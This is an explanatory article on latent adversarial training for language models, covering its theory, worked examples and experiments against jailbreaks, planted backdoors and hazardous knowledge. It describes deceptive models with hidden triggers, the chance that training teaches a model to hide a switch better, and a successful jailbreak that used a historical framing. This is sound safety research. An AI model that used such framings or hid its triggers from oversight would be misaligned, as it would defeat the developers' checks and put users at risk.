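# Latent Adversarial Training of Language Models

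## What is latent adversarial training, and where did it come from?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a way of fine-tuning a neural network so that it keeps behaving well when something disturbs its internal computation. A search procedure, called the adversary, looks for a small change to the numbers the network computes internally that makes it misbehave. Training then adjusts the network to behave well despite that change. The idea began with image classifiers. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to large language models, mostly to make them harder to trick into assisting with harmful requests, but also to remove hidden triggers and hazardous knowledge.

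Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, refuses when asked how to build a bomb. But if a well-chosen vector of numbers is added to its intermediate results halfway through the computation, it starts writing the instructions in response to the same request. Latent adversarial training (LAT) leaves the vector in and trains the model to refuse anyway. It then searches for a new vector that makes the updated model comply, and repeats the two steps many times. After training, the model is used normally, without added vectors. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Llama-2-7B-chat in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adding vectors at four depths at once.

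### Where the vector goes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, called the token's embedding, and passes those vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B-chat). The numbers the model computes for a token at a given layer are its activations, or latents. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, keep one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

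That makes the residual stream an easy place to interfere. If $h$ is the vector for some token after layer 16, the adversary replaces it with $h + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation, and the remaining layers process the sum as if earlier layers had produced it. The adversary can also perturb other quantities, such as the intermediate vectors that determine which tokens influence which. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried this too in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, but consistently got their best results from perturbing the residual stream.

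Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour its developers want. This training uses a loss, a number that is high when the output is far from the desired one, and a gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the model's weights to lower the loss. Adversarial training is fine-tuning on inputs chosen because the model fails on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) proposed generating examples that make the model fail and training on them, for cases where a single failure could be catastrophic.

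Adversarial training works less well than one would hope. Ziegler's group used it to train text classifiers, but Casper and colleagues note that the classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable to the same method of attack that had produced the training examples. This may be partly because a model can memorise the attacks, or learn a superficial feature they share, without learning the concept its developers intended.

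### Why the same method for jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone planted during training to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. These look like separate problems, and mostly separate groups of researchers have worked on them.

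Ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave unwanted behaviour recoverable. A model that refuses a plain request for bomb instructions may answer when the request comes inside a role-play or in a rare language. A backdoored model can behave perfectly throughout safety training, however long, if the trigger never appears in the training data. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, adversarial training even strengthened a backdoor that made a model misbehave when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Researchers have also restored dormant capabilities by deleting some of a model's weights or by fine-tuning it on a handful of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who likened fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities.

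If that picture is roughly right, developers face the same problem in each case. The model can still produce the bad behaviour, but the developer has no input that triggers it, and fine-tuning corrects only behaviour that appears during training. An adversary that edits activations can trigger the behaviour directly, without that input. Training under such edits might then remove the mechanisms behind the behaviour, but this hypothesis is harder to test than it sounds.

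### Text is hard to attack by gradient

Finding an image that makes a model fail is nearly automatic. Pixels are numbers, so a computer can calculate how a tiny change in each one affects the loss, then adjust them all in the direction that increases it most. Text is made of discrete tokens, and no token is 1% of the way from "bomb" to "cake", so a small step along the gradient doesn't produce valid text.

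One way around this is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients as hints about which tokens to swap, then tries many swaps and keeps the best. It finds real jailbreaks, but slowly, and adversarial training needs fresh attacks throughout the run. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that R2D2, a defence that runs GCG inside the training loop, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain training on refusals. Their own method, which perturbs both embeddings and deeper activations, needed 9 times as many. The gap between the two methods in GPU hours was about 36-fold, which is still large enough to determine whether a small academic group can run the experiment. It was smaller than the gap in passes because pass counts don't reflect how much of the work can run in parallel.

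Activations are continuous, like pixels, so the gradient method works on them unchanged. Casper and colleagues also prefer them because the space of possible inputs is vast compared with the few features that matter to a task, and a network builds more compressed and abstract representations of those features as it processes an input. A modest change to the activations might therefore trigger a failure that would otherwise take a bizarre and very specific prompt. This is a plausibility argument, and it depends on the failure having a compact representation to perturb.

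### Pseudo-inputs and the Surgeon

The idea of attacking a model's internals to make it safe has two separate origins, in AI alignment theory and in computer vision. On the alignment side, Casper and colleagues credit online posts by Paul Christiano (*Worst-case guarantees*, 2019), Evan Hubinger (2019) and Adam Jermyn (2022).

Christiano was concerned about models that do well on average but do something terrible on some input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) sets out the framework. The aim is a model that always behaves "acceptably", a low bar that allows honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting. The obvious plan, training an adversary to find inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably and penalising the model for them, misses inputs that are impossible to produce during training. The standard example uses RSA-2048, a very large number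 that is the product of two primes nobody has publicly identified. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees the two factors. It could check them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour.

Christiano's answer was to relax the adversary's job. It no longer has to produce the input, only a description of it, such as "an input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. It should be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model would behave unacceptably, if there is one, and it should also remain feasible for a good model to have none. The second requirement rules out descriptions like "whatever inputs would make this model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass. Hubinger preferred to weight pseudo-inputs by how likely they are. He approximated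 the risk in deployment by the worst case over pseudo-inputs $\alpha$ of

$$P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha),$$

with both probabilities taken over the situations the model will actually meet. Somebody, or some trusted system, then has to estimate those probabilities, and Hubinger thought this would depend heavily on tools for seeing inside the model. As an engineering plan it was a long way from anything one could run.

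Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, made the idea concrete by letting the adversary edit activations. He calls the model in training the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. After the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon, which can see the Agent's internal state and output, searches for a change to the internal state that makes the Agent do badly. Training then updates the Agent on the result, treating the Surgeon's change as a constant. The RSA-2048 case now looks much easier, since the Surgeon doesn't have to factor anything. It only has to find and activate the part of the internal state that represents "I have seen the factors". Jermyn compares the Surgeon's edits to intrusive thoughts, which the Agent should learn not to act on.

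Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple piece of software, closer to a fuzzer (a program that feeds corrupted data to other programs to see what breaks) than to a second neural network that might have aims of its own. The Surgeon also needs limits, because without them it can always make the model fail. For example, it can make a model print "kill" by pushing the final layer towards that word, and no amount of training will prevent this. So Jermyn proposed keeping it away from the last few layers, limiting it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

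One commenter on the post pointed out that a cap on each individual change could defeat the purpose. If the switch is a single activation that jumps from very small to very large, a capped Surgeon cannot flip it directly. It has to find small changes upstream that add up to a flip, which may be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Current practice is close to this. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, limit the overall length of the perturbation at each layer but not how it is distributed.

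Another objection still applies. Training against a Surgeon rewards the Agent for having no switch that this Surgeon can find, which could mean having no switch or having a better-hidden one. Jermyn acknowledged this pressure but hoped that real robustness would be the easier solution to reach. He thought LAT would come too late for models that were already deceptive, so his plan required it from the beginning of training. The language-model experiments of 2024 instead applied LAT as a late round of fine-tuning to models that had already learned the unwanted behaviour.

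### From image classifiers to language models

One commenter asked Jermyn whether anybody had tried this. Computer vision researchers had, though not to address deceptive models. In 2018, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers at the scale of ImageNet, the field's standard collection of labelled photographs. According to Casper and colleagues, this and similar work used latent perturbations as an efficient way to make classifiers more robust to small pixel changes, while reducing accuracy on ordinary images less than adversarial training usually does.

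From 2019 onwards, language researchers developed a shallower version of this method. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so researchers instead perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They trained small language models under these perturbations to improve robustness, or sometimes just accuracy on new data. By 2023, several groups had also shown that adding the right vector at a deeper layer of a large language model could change its high-level behaviour. As far as Casper's group knew, nobody had yet used such vectors for training.

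In March 2024, Casper and colleagues combined the alignment researchers' goal with the vision researchers' method and applied them to models of up to 7 billion parameters. The perturbations stand in for inputs that nobody has found yet, such as next year's jailbreak or a trigger known only to whoever planted it. Casper and colleagues state explicitly that they do not expect attackers to edit activations. Users of a hosted chatbot can only send it text, and someone who has downloaded the weights and can edit activations can also retrain the model. Many of the internal states that an adversary can create correspond to no possible input, so LAT trains against some dangers that could never occur in the hope of covering real ones.

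A fair test of such a method uses attacks that were not used in training, so the group trained an image classifier against one kind of attack and tested it on 18 others. They scored each method by the trade-offs it offered between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, and LAT improved that score by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the checkpoints from ordinary adversarial training were less robust to the new attacks than the classifier had been before that training. LAT's advantage was only 1.1% for a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, tested on adversarial examples written by people. The baseline in that test was training with embedding perturbations, since the group did not train on adversarial text. They did not test jailbreaks. They also found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and more work to configure.

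In early 2024, the case for LAT in language models rested mostly on an analogy with images. The adversary in those experiments also pushed the model away from the right answer without pushing it towards any particular output. Sheshadri and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, instead used an adversary that searches for perturbations that make a specific bad output likely, such as compliance with a harmful request. They used it to strengthen existing defences against jailbreaks, backdoors and hazardous knowledge. The preprint came out in July 2024, and the journal version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Every LAT run in the preprint fitted on a single data-centre GPU and took less than 12 hours.

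## How does the training loop work, and what would success guarantee?

Casper and colleagues describe LAT by splitting the model into two functions at the layer the adversary perturbs. The first, $f$, turns text into activations, and the second, $g$, turns those activations into probabilities for the next token. Without a perturbation, the model's output for a prompt $x$ is $g(f(x))$.

For a prompt of $s$ tokens, $f(x)$ is a table of numbers with $s$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream (4,096 in Llama-2-7B-chat). The adversary adds the perturbation $\delta$, a table of the same shape, to $f(x)$ entry by entry.

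### A minimum around a maximum

Let $y$ be the output the developer wants, such as a refusal, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on that output. Adversarial training in input space, as vision researchers do it, solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

LAT moves the perturbation to the other side of $f$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

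Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, in both halves of the model, and $i$ counts the training examples. For each example, the inner maximization finds the perturbation that makes the loss largest, with length at most the budget $\epsilon$. The outer minimization then chooses the weights to make these largest losses small. Length usually means the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

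This is the untargeted form of LAT, in which the adversary only pushes the model away from $y$. Casper and colleagues used it in their 2024 experiments.

Vision researchers adopted this min-max form because solving it would guarantee robustness. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, explains that if the inner maximum is small, no perturbation within the budget fools the network, even one nobody has thought of. By contrast, Hubinger points out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that ordinary training with good behaviour added to the loss gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds once deployment differs from training.

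### One pass through the loop

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a network with billions of weights. In practice, training alternates between a rough attempt at the maximum and a small step towards the minimum:

1. **Forward pass.** Run a training prompt through $f$ and record the activations $h = f(x)$.
2. **Gradient step on the perturbation.** Run $g$ on $h + \delta$, compute the loss, and calculate how it would change with each entry of $\delta$. Move $\delta$ a short way in the direction that raises the loss. The weights stay fixed.
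3. **Projection.** If $\delta$ is now longer than the budget, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction, which means multiplying it by $\epsilon / \|\delta\|$. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a set number of times.
4. **Weight update.** Hold $\delta$ fixed and leave it in place. Compute the loss on the desired output again, and this time move the weights in the direction that lowers it.

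The next batch of prompts gets new perturbations. Repeating the gradient step and projection is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here the steps go uphill. PGD is the inner step of training, and the weight update is the outer step. The prompt and the weights don't change during the inner step, so $f$ gives the same $h$ each time. A program can store $h$ and rerun only $g$ for each new $\delta$, so the search takes less computation the deeper the perturbed layer is.

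The weight update holds $\delta$ fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined by a maximum, shows that this makes no difference for an infinitesimal step. If $\delta$ is the single worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient with $\delta$ held fixed. PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so the update is approximate too.

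The search also doesn't have to use gradients. Jermyn, in *Latent Adversarial Training*, considered generating changes at random and keeping the damaging ones. Random changes do very little in a space this large, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, and most directions don't affect the behaviour in question. Casper's group therefore trained some models under random perturbations as a control, using the same length as the adversarial ones. Any advantage of LAT over that control must come from the choice of direction.

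### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model has one token, two activations and one decision to make. For a certain harmful prompt, $f$ produces $h = (1.0, 0.5)$. The rest of the model, $g$, consists of two readout weights, $w = (3, 4)$. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and passes the score through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. That probability is the model's chance of refusing:

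$$w \cdot h = 3 \times 1.0 + 4 \times 0.5 = 5, \qquad \sigma(5) = 0.993.$$

The adversary lowers the score fastest by moving directly against $w$. Since $w$ has length 5, that direction is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, and each unit of distance takes 5 off the score. With a budget of 0.8 and steps of length 0.3, PGD goes like this:

| Stage | Perturbation | Score | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 5.0 | 0.993 |
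| After one step | (−0.18, −0.24) | 3.5 | 0.971 |
| After two steps | (−0.36, −0.48) | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| After three steps, before projection | (−0.54, −0.72) | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| After projection | (−0.48, −0.64) | 1.0 | 0.731 |

Further steps overshoot the budget and land back on the same point, so the search ends. With a budget of 1.2, the adversary would reach a score of −1 and a refusal probability of 0.269. The point where refusing and complying are equally likely is exactly 1.0 from the original activation.

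The weight update uses the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the chance of refusing. The gradient for the readout weights is $-(1-p)(h+\delta)$, and the gradient that travels back into $f$ is $-(1-p)\,w$. Both contain the factor $1-p$, which scales the update. On the clean prompt this factor is only 0.0067, because the model already refuses. Under the perturbation of length 0.8 it is 0.269, about forty times as large. Refusal training on prompts that a model already refuses soon yields almost no gradient, and the perturbation makes the gradient larger again.

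For the readout weights, the gain is closer to nineteenfold because the perturbed activation, $(0.52, -0.14)$, is only about half as long as the clean one. One update with a learning rate of 1 moves $w$ to about $(3.14, 3.96)$ and raises the refusal probability under the new worst perturbation from 0.731 to 0.746. The same update on the clean example raises it by less than 0.001.

Clean training increases both weights, while training under the perturbation increases the first and decreases the second, because the attack turned the second activation negative while the first stayed positive. The model therefore shifts its reliance towards the first activation.

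No choice of weights makes this readout robust to a budget of 1.2. The break-even point is farthest away when $w$ points in the same direction as $h$, and even then it is only 1.118 away, the length of $h$. To do better, training has to change $f$ so that harmful prompts produce activations of greater length. If it can't, the adversary succeeds every time. Jermyn thought this failure would at least be easy to notice, since the model would do badly after every edit.

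If all the training examples are harmful prompts paired with refusals, a model can do almost perfectly on the min-max objective by refusing everything. For example, a readout with a constant term can add 100 to every score, so that the model refuses even a request for a cake recipe. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues add a benign loss, which they compute on harmless prompts without perturbation.

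### Why training on activations could cover unseen prompts

All the points within distance $\epsilon$ of an activation form a ball around it (a disc, in the two-dimensional example). Suppose that somebody invents a jailbreak $x'$ next year, and that its activations $f(x')$ fall inside the ball around those of a training prompt $x$. Then the difference $f(x') - f(x)$ is one of the perturbations that the inner maximum already took into account. The second half of the model receives only numbers. It computes the same output whether those numbers came from a clever prompt or from a plain prompt plus a perturbation. It follows that

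$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x')),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big).$$

If the right-hand side is small, the jailbreak fails, and nobody needed to know about it in advance.

Mathematicians call this a relaxation, which means replacing a set that is hard to search with a larger one that contains it and is easier to search. Prompts are hard to search partly because there are so many of them. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The ball of latent perturbations is also enormous, but gradients can guide the search through it. Casper and colleagues wrote that, because latent attacks relax input attacks, LAT "may also be a useful strategy" for stronger assurances in high-stakes applications.

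In the example, one disguised version of the harmful request has activation $(0.7, 0.1)$. It lies 0.5 from the training prompt, within the budget of 0.8, and the model refuses it with probability 0.924, above the minimum of 0.731 that holds everywhere in the disc. Another disguised version has activation $(0.22, -0.54)$, which is 1.3 from the training prompt and so outside a budget of either 0.8 or 1.2. Its score is −1.5, and the model refuses it with probability only 0.18.

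The model can still behave well on a prompt outside the ball. An activation at $(1.8, -0.1)$ is 1.0 away from the training prompt and still scores 5, because it moved perpendicular to $w$. Coverage is sufficient for good behaviour but not necessary, so a LAT-trained model's resistance to a real jailbreak in a test doesn't show that the jailbreak was inside any ball. Training may have changed the model in some way that happens to generalise.

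The guarantee also weakens as the loss inside the ball rises. If a prompt's refusal probability sits at the floor of 0.731 and the model samples each reply independently, ten attempts produce at least one harmful reply about 96% of the time. The loss is harder to interpret with real text, because training code commonly averages it over tokens. An average loss of 0.1 on a 20-token refusal adds up to 2, so the model gives that exact wording a probability of only $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Much of the remaining 86% may be refusals in other words, but the loss doesn't distinguish these from bomb instructions.

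### Jailbreaks can land outside the ball

The whole argument depends on the jailbreak's activations lying within the budget. The training loop can't check this, because the jailbreaks of interest haven't been found yet.

The two-dimensional example also hides a more basic problem, which is that prompts can differ in length. A plain harmful request might be 15 tokens long and a role-play jailbreak 400. Their activations are then tables of different shapes, and the distance between them isn't defined without a rule for which rows to compare. Comparing only the last token isn't enough, because later layers also read the activations of earlier tokens. Taken literally, then, the inequality covers only rewordings with exactly as many tokens as the training prompt. It doesn't cover an attack that appends a string of gibberish, as GCG does, or one that wraps the request in a story. LAT may well help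 against those attacks, but explaining why requires a hypothesis about how models represent harmful requests, namely that the attacks act through much the same internal features as some perturbation in the ball. This hypothesis doesn't follow from the geometry alone.

Training also changes which disguises the ball covers. Each weight update changes $f$, and with it the activations of every prompt, so a disguise that starts 0.5 from a training prompt may end up 1.3 away. In the example, $f$ could simply double all its activations. This would double the distance to the break-even point and make a fixed budget of 0.8 look easy to withstand. But it would also double the distance between the two prompts, moving the nearer disguise from 0.5 to 1.0 away, outside the ball. Any coverage therefore has to hold for the finished model, regardless of the distances at the start of training.

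Sheshadri and colleagues found by manual testing that gaps remain. Their LAT-trained version of Llama-3-8B was relatively difficult to jailbreak, but a user succeeded by claiming to be studying twentieth-century history, asking about the history of Molotov cocktails, and then asking how one is made. They had trained the model with a targeted adversary, but the same argument about coverage applies. There are at least three possible explanations for the failure. The prompt's activations may have been outside every ball, inside one at a point the search missed, or at a point where training had lowered the loss without making it small. We can't tell which from the transcript alone.

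### The search finds a bad perturbation, not provably the worst

In the two-dimensional example, PGD finds the true worst case because the score is a linear function of the activations, so the direction that lowers it fastest is the same everywhere. Real networks aren't linear, and PGD can miss the worst case. Suppose the toy model also has a switch that makes it comply whenever the first activation exceeds 1.6. The switch is only 0.6 from the training prompt's activation, inside the budget of 0.8, but the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect it because a small move in that direction doesn't trigger it. PGD moves the other way and stops at $(0.52, -0.14)$, where the refusal probability is 0.731. The point $(1.65, 0.5)$ is closer to the starting point and produces compliance every time.

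The guarantee depends on the right-hand side of the inequality above, the true maximum. Training measures only the loss at the point PGD found, which can be lower. A jailbreak inside the ball can have any loss up to the true maximum, so its loss can exceed the one PGD found. A small training loss therefore does not bound the jailbreak's loss, and LAT gives no certificate of robustness, even for prompts inside the ball.

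The case for trusting PGD anyway is empirical. Madry and colleagues acknowledged that the inner problem has no efficient general solution, but in experiments on image classifiers they found its local maxima "surprisingly tractable". They argued that PGD was close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and large enough networks trained against it resisted a wide range of other attacks. These results don't establish that the inner problem is as tractable over a language model's activations, especially when the model has a planted trigger, which is designed to work like a switch.

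Jermyn raised a worse possibility, that a model's internal calculations might be in effect encrypted, so that no change made at a distance from the output reliably controls what the model does. He thought this unlikely except in models actively trying to deceive their developers, but those are the models that the alignment researchers' version of LAT was meant for.

A guarantee would need an upper bound on the worst case or on the probability of failure, and a search that finds no failures provides neither. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, has proposed research on the probability of failure. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents ways to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without having to find an input that makes it do so.

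### Most of the ball corresponds to no prompt

Nearly all points in the ball are extra cases that the relaxation adds, because the ball contains infinitely many points and prompts up to any given length produce only finitely many activations.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports experiments on a related question, whether any prompt can produce the same activations as steering. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and the experiments used vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona in ordinary chat models. Trying every prompt is impossible, so the researchers instead used SipIt, an algorithm that works backwards from activations to text, and prompts filled with many examples of a behaviour. The results are evidence that no matching prompt exists.

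That supports the general picture, but LAT doesn't need an exact match. Training on a perturbed state is useful if some prompt comes close enough to that state to make the model do the same thing. If no prompt comes anywhere near it, the model has used some of its capacity on an impossible situation. To guard against this, Casper's group clipped each perturbed activation to the range of values seen in the same batch of unperturbed examples. This keeps the individual values plausible, but their combination may still be one that never occurs.

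The min-max objective also drops the probability weights of Hubinger's 2019 framework. The loss depends only on the worst point inside the ball, even if that point is the least likely.

Another possible problem, besides wasted capacity, is that the ball can contain activations from harmless prompts. In the example, suppose a question about fireworks safety produces the activation $(0.6, 0.0)$. It lies 0.64 from the harmful training prompt, so the objective trains the model to refuse there, while any benign loss on the same question trains it to answer. The readout $g$ can't do both at a single point. Unless $f$ learns to move the two prompts further apart, the model becomes less robust or less helpful. A larger budget covers more jailbreaks but also more harmless questions.

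### Do latent failures track failures on prompts?

No theorem guarantees that models that withstand latent attacks will also withstand prompt attacks, but Che and colleagues tested whether they tend to. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one public release, produced with eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology. They attacked each version in eleven ways, five that changed the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights. They measured each attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

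The latent attack's success correlated with that of the best prompt attack on the same model. Three factors accounted for 89% of the variation across all eleven attacks, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. The relaxation argument is useful in practice only if roughly this is true. But many of the 65 models were checkpoints from the same training runs and therefore not independent, so Che's group did not treat its p-values as formal tests.

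Correlations weakened when the UK AI Security Institute ran a private attack that the rest of the team had not seen. The paper lists pruning (deleting some weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text as the attacks that were still predictive. In a parallel experiment on jailbreaks, with only nine models, the team found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering attacks and prompt attacks, although tampering attacks did correlate well with a proprietary jailbreak method that uses several turns of conversation.

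These latent attacks also differed from those in LAT's training loop. Che's group searched for a single perturbation that worked across all prompts, so that success would indicate recovered knowledge and not just an answer forced for one question. LAT computes a new perturbation for each example, which gives the adversary more freedom but makes the adversary's successes harder to interpret.

A correlation is still weaker than the inequality, under which the worst latent attack must do at least as much damage as any prompt it covers. Che and colleagues claimed something like this only for fine-tuning attacks that trained the model on a small set of examples. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and the Institute's prompt attack on 60.

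## What changes when the perturbation has a target?

The adversary described so far only lowers the probability of the desired output. Given a request for bomb instructions, it succeeds as soon as the model stops refusing, even if the model writes a string of commas or a soup recipe instead of the instructions. Training the model to resist perturbations that produce such irrelevant text does little for safety.

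Targeted LAT gives the adversary a particular bad answer to push towards. If $y$ is the refusal and $\tilde{y}$ is a harmful answer to the same prompt, the two adversaries solve different problems:

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

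An untargeted perturbation makes the refusal unlikely, while a targeted one makes a specific harmful answer likely. PGD works for both, but the targeted search lowers its loss instead of raising it. Sheshadri and colleagues mention two groups that had similar ideas at about the same time. Xhonneux and colleagues trained against targeted perturbations of the embeddings, and Zeng and colleagues used targeted LAT, but only to remove backdoors.

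### Three texts per example

Untargeted LAT needs prompts and good answers. Targeted LAT also needs a bad answer to each prompt, so every training example contains a harmful request, a harmless completion and a harmful completion. Writing thousands of these by hand is tedious, and a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests won't generate the harmful completions.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had three models write the three parts. They showed Mistral-7B, an open model, a few requests at a time from AdvBench, an existing collection of harmful requests, and had it write more of the same kind. They kept the medium-length requests, grouped them by meaning and took one from each group to avoid near-duplicates. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had tuned to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-chat was instructed to refuse the requests and wrote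 the refusals.

The group's version of Llama-2-7B-chat therefore learned from refusals in its own style, while the harmful answers came from Zephyr. The adversary has to make Llama produce Zephyr's text, so it presumably uses some of its perturbation budget to match Zephyr's phrasing. A smaller perturbation could be enough to make Llama comply in its own words, and this search might not find it.

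### Two losses with the labels swapped

The paper calls the harmless completion $c$, for chosen, and the harmful one $r$, for rejected. (So $r$ is not the refusal.) Write $P_\delta(\cdot)$ for the probability that the model gives to a completion while the perturbation is in place. For each example, the adversary looks for the $\delta$ within its budget that minimises the attack loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(r) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\delta(c)\big).$$

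The first term is small when the harmful answer is likely, and the second is small when the refusal is unlikely. Minimizing the second term is roughly what the untargeted adversary does. The targeted adversary therefore pushes the model both towards the harmful answer and away from the refusal.

Training then holds $\delta$ fixed and changes the weights to reduce the defence loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\delta(c) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P_\delta(r)\big),$$

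which is the attack loss with $c$ and $r$ exchanged. The first term pulls the model towards the refusal, and the second pushes it away from the harmful answer. With $\delta$ set to zero, this is the loss that the group uses for plain refusal training, so LAT changes the conditions under which the model learns to refuse but not the lesson itself.

The away term is $-\log(1-P_\delta(r))$ rather than $+\log P_\delta(r)$. Both fall as the harmful answer becomes less likely, but $+\log P_\delta(r)$ has no lower bound, so the model could keep reducing it by making an already negligible probability smaller, damaging everything else it has learned. The term $-\log(1-P_\delta(r))$ cannot fall below zero. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds of the harmful answer equals $P_\delta(r)$, so the training pressure on it weakens as the answer becomes unlikely.

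For real text, it matters whether the away term applies to whole completions or to single tokens. Suppose a harmful answer has 100 tokens, and the model assigns each token a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones. The whole answer then has probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, so the away term for the whole string would be almost exactly zero, even though the model is more or less reciting the answer. Applied token by token, the term is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30, at every position. Sheshadri and colleagues write the refusal losses for whole completions, but their unlearning losses contain an explicit sum over tokens, and the away term is useful here only if it is applied per token.

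The token-by-token version penalizes the most predictable tokens most, and these are often grammatical words, such as the "of" in "instead of". If the model gives "of" a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 4.6, which is larger than the penalty for any chemical name in the same sentence that the model predicts with less certainty. As a side effect, the model learns to avoid ordinary English in harmful answers, and training must also keep this from spreading to harmless ones.

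### A worked example

Treat each completion as a single choice again. Before the search, the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.30 and the refusal 0.60, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. The attack loss, in natural logarithms, is

$$-\log 0.30 - \log 0.40 = 1.20 + 0.92 = 2.12.$$

Suppose PGD finds a perturbation that raises the harmful answer to 0.70 and lowers the refusal to 0.20. The attack loss falls to $-\log 0.70 - \log 0.80 = 0.58$. With the same perturbation in place, the defence loss is

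$$-\log 0.20 - \log 0.30 = 1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81.$$

Without the perturbation it would have been 0.87.

Now suppose another perturbation of the same length mostly produces gibberish.

| State of the model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Anything else | Attack loss | Defence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.87 |
| Perturbation towards the harmful answer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 2.81 |
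| Perturbation towards gibberish | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.66 | 3.22 |

An untargeted adversary selects the gibberish state, because the refusal is least likely there. The targeted adversary selects the harmful state, where its loss is lower (0.58 against 1.66). In the gibberish state, most of the defence loss comes from the missing refusal, and the away term contributes only 0.22 to the weight update's loss. In the harmful state, the away term contributes 1.20, and its push on the log-odds of the harmful answer is three and a half times as strong (0.70 against 0.20). The targeted adversary therefore makes the behaviour the developer is worried about likely, and the weight update corrects it.

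But the table also shows that the targeted adversary does not choose the state with the highest defence loss, so targeted LAT is no longer a min-max problem. Minimising the attack loss would be the same as maximising the defence loss if the model could only refuse or give the harmful answer, because raising one probability would lower the other. But the model can also write other things, so the perturbation that minimises the attack loss may not maximise the defence loss. Danskin's theorem, which justified holding $\delta$ fixed during the weight update, no longer justifies it here, because the theorem applies when the inner search maximises the same function that the outer step reduces.

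A narrower guarantee survives. Since the two probabilities add up to at most 1, $1-P_\delta(c)$ is at least $P_\delta(r)$, and so the attack loss is at most $-2\log P_\delta(r)$. If the smallest attack loss anywhere in the ball is $m$, it follows that

$$P_\delta(r) \le e^{-m/2}$$

for every perturbation within the budget. At $m = 9.2$, no perturbation gives the harmful answer a probability above about 1%. This still requires an exact search, which PGD doesn't provide, and it covers one particular answer. A model that never reproduces Zephyr's bomb instructions might write its own.

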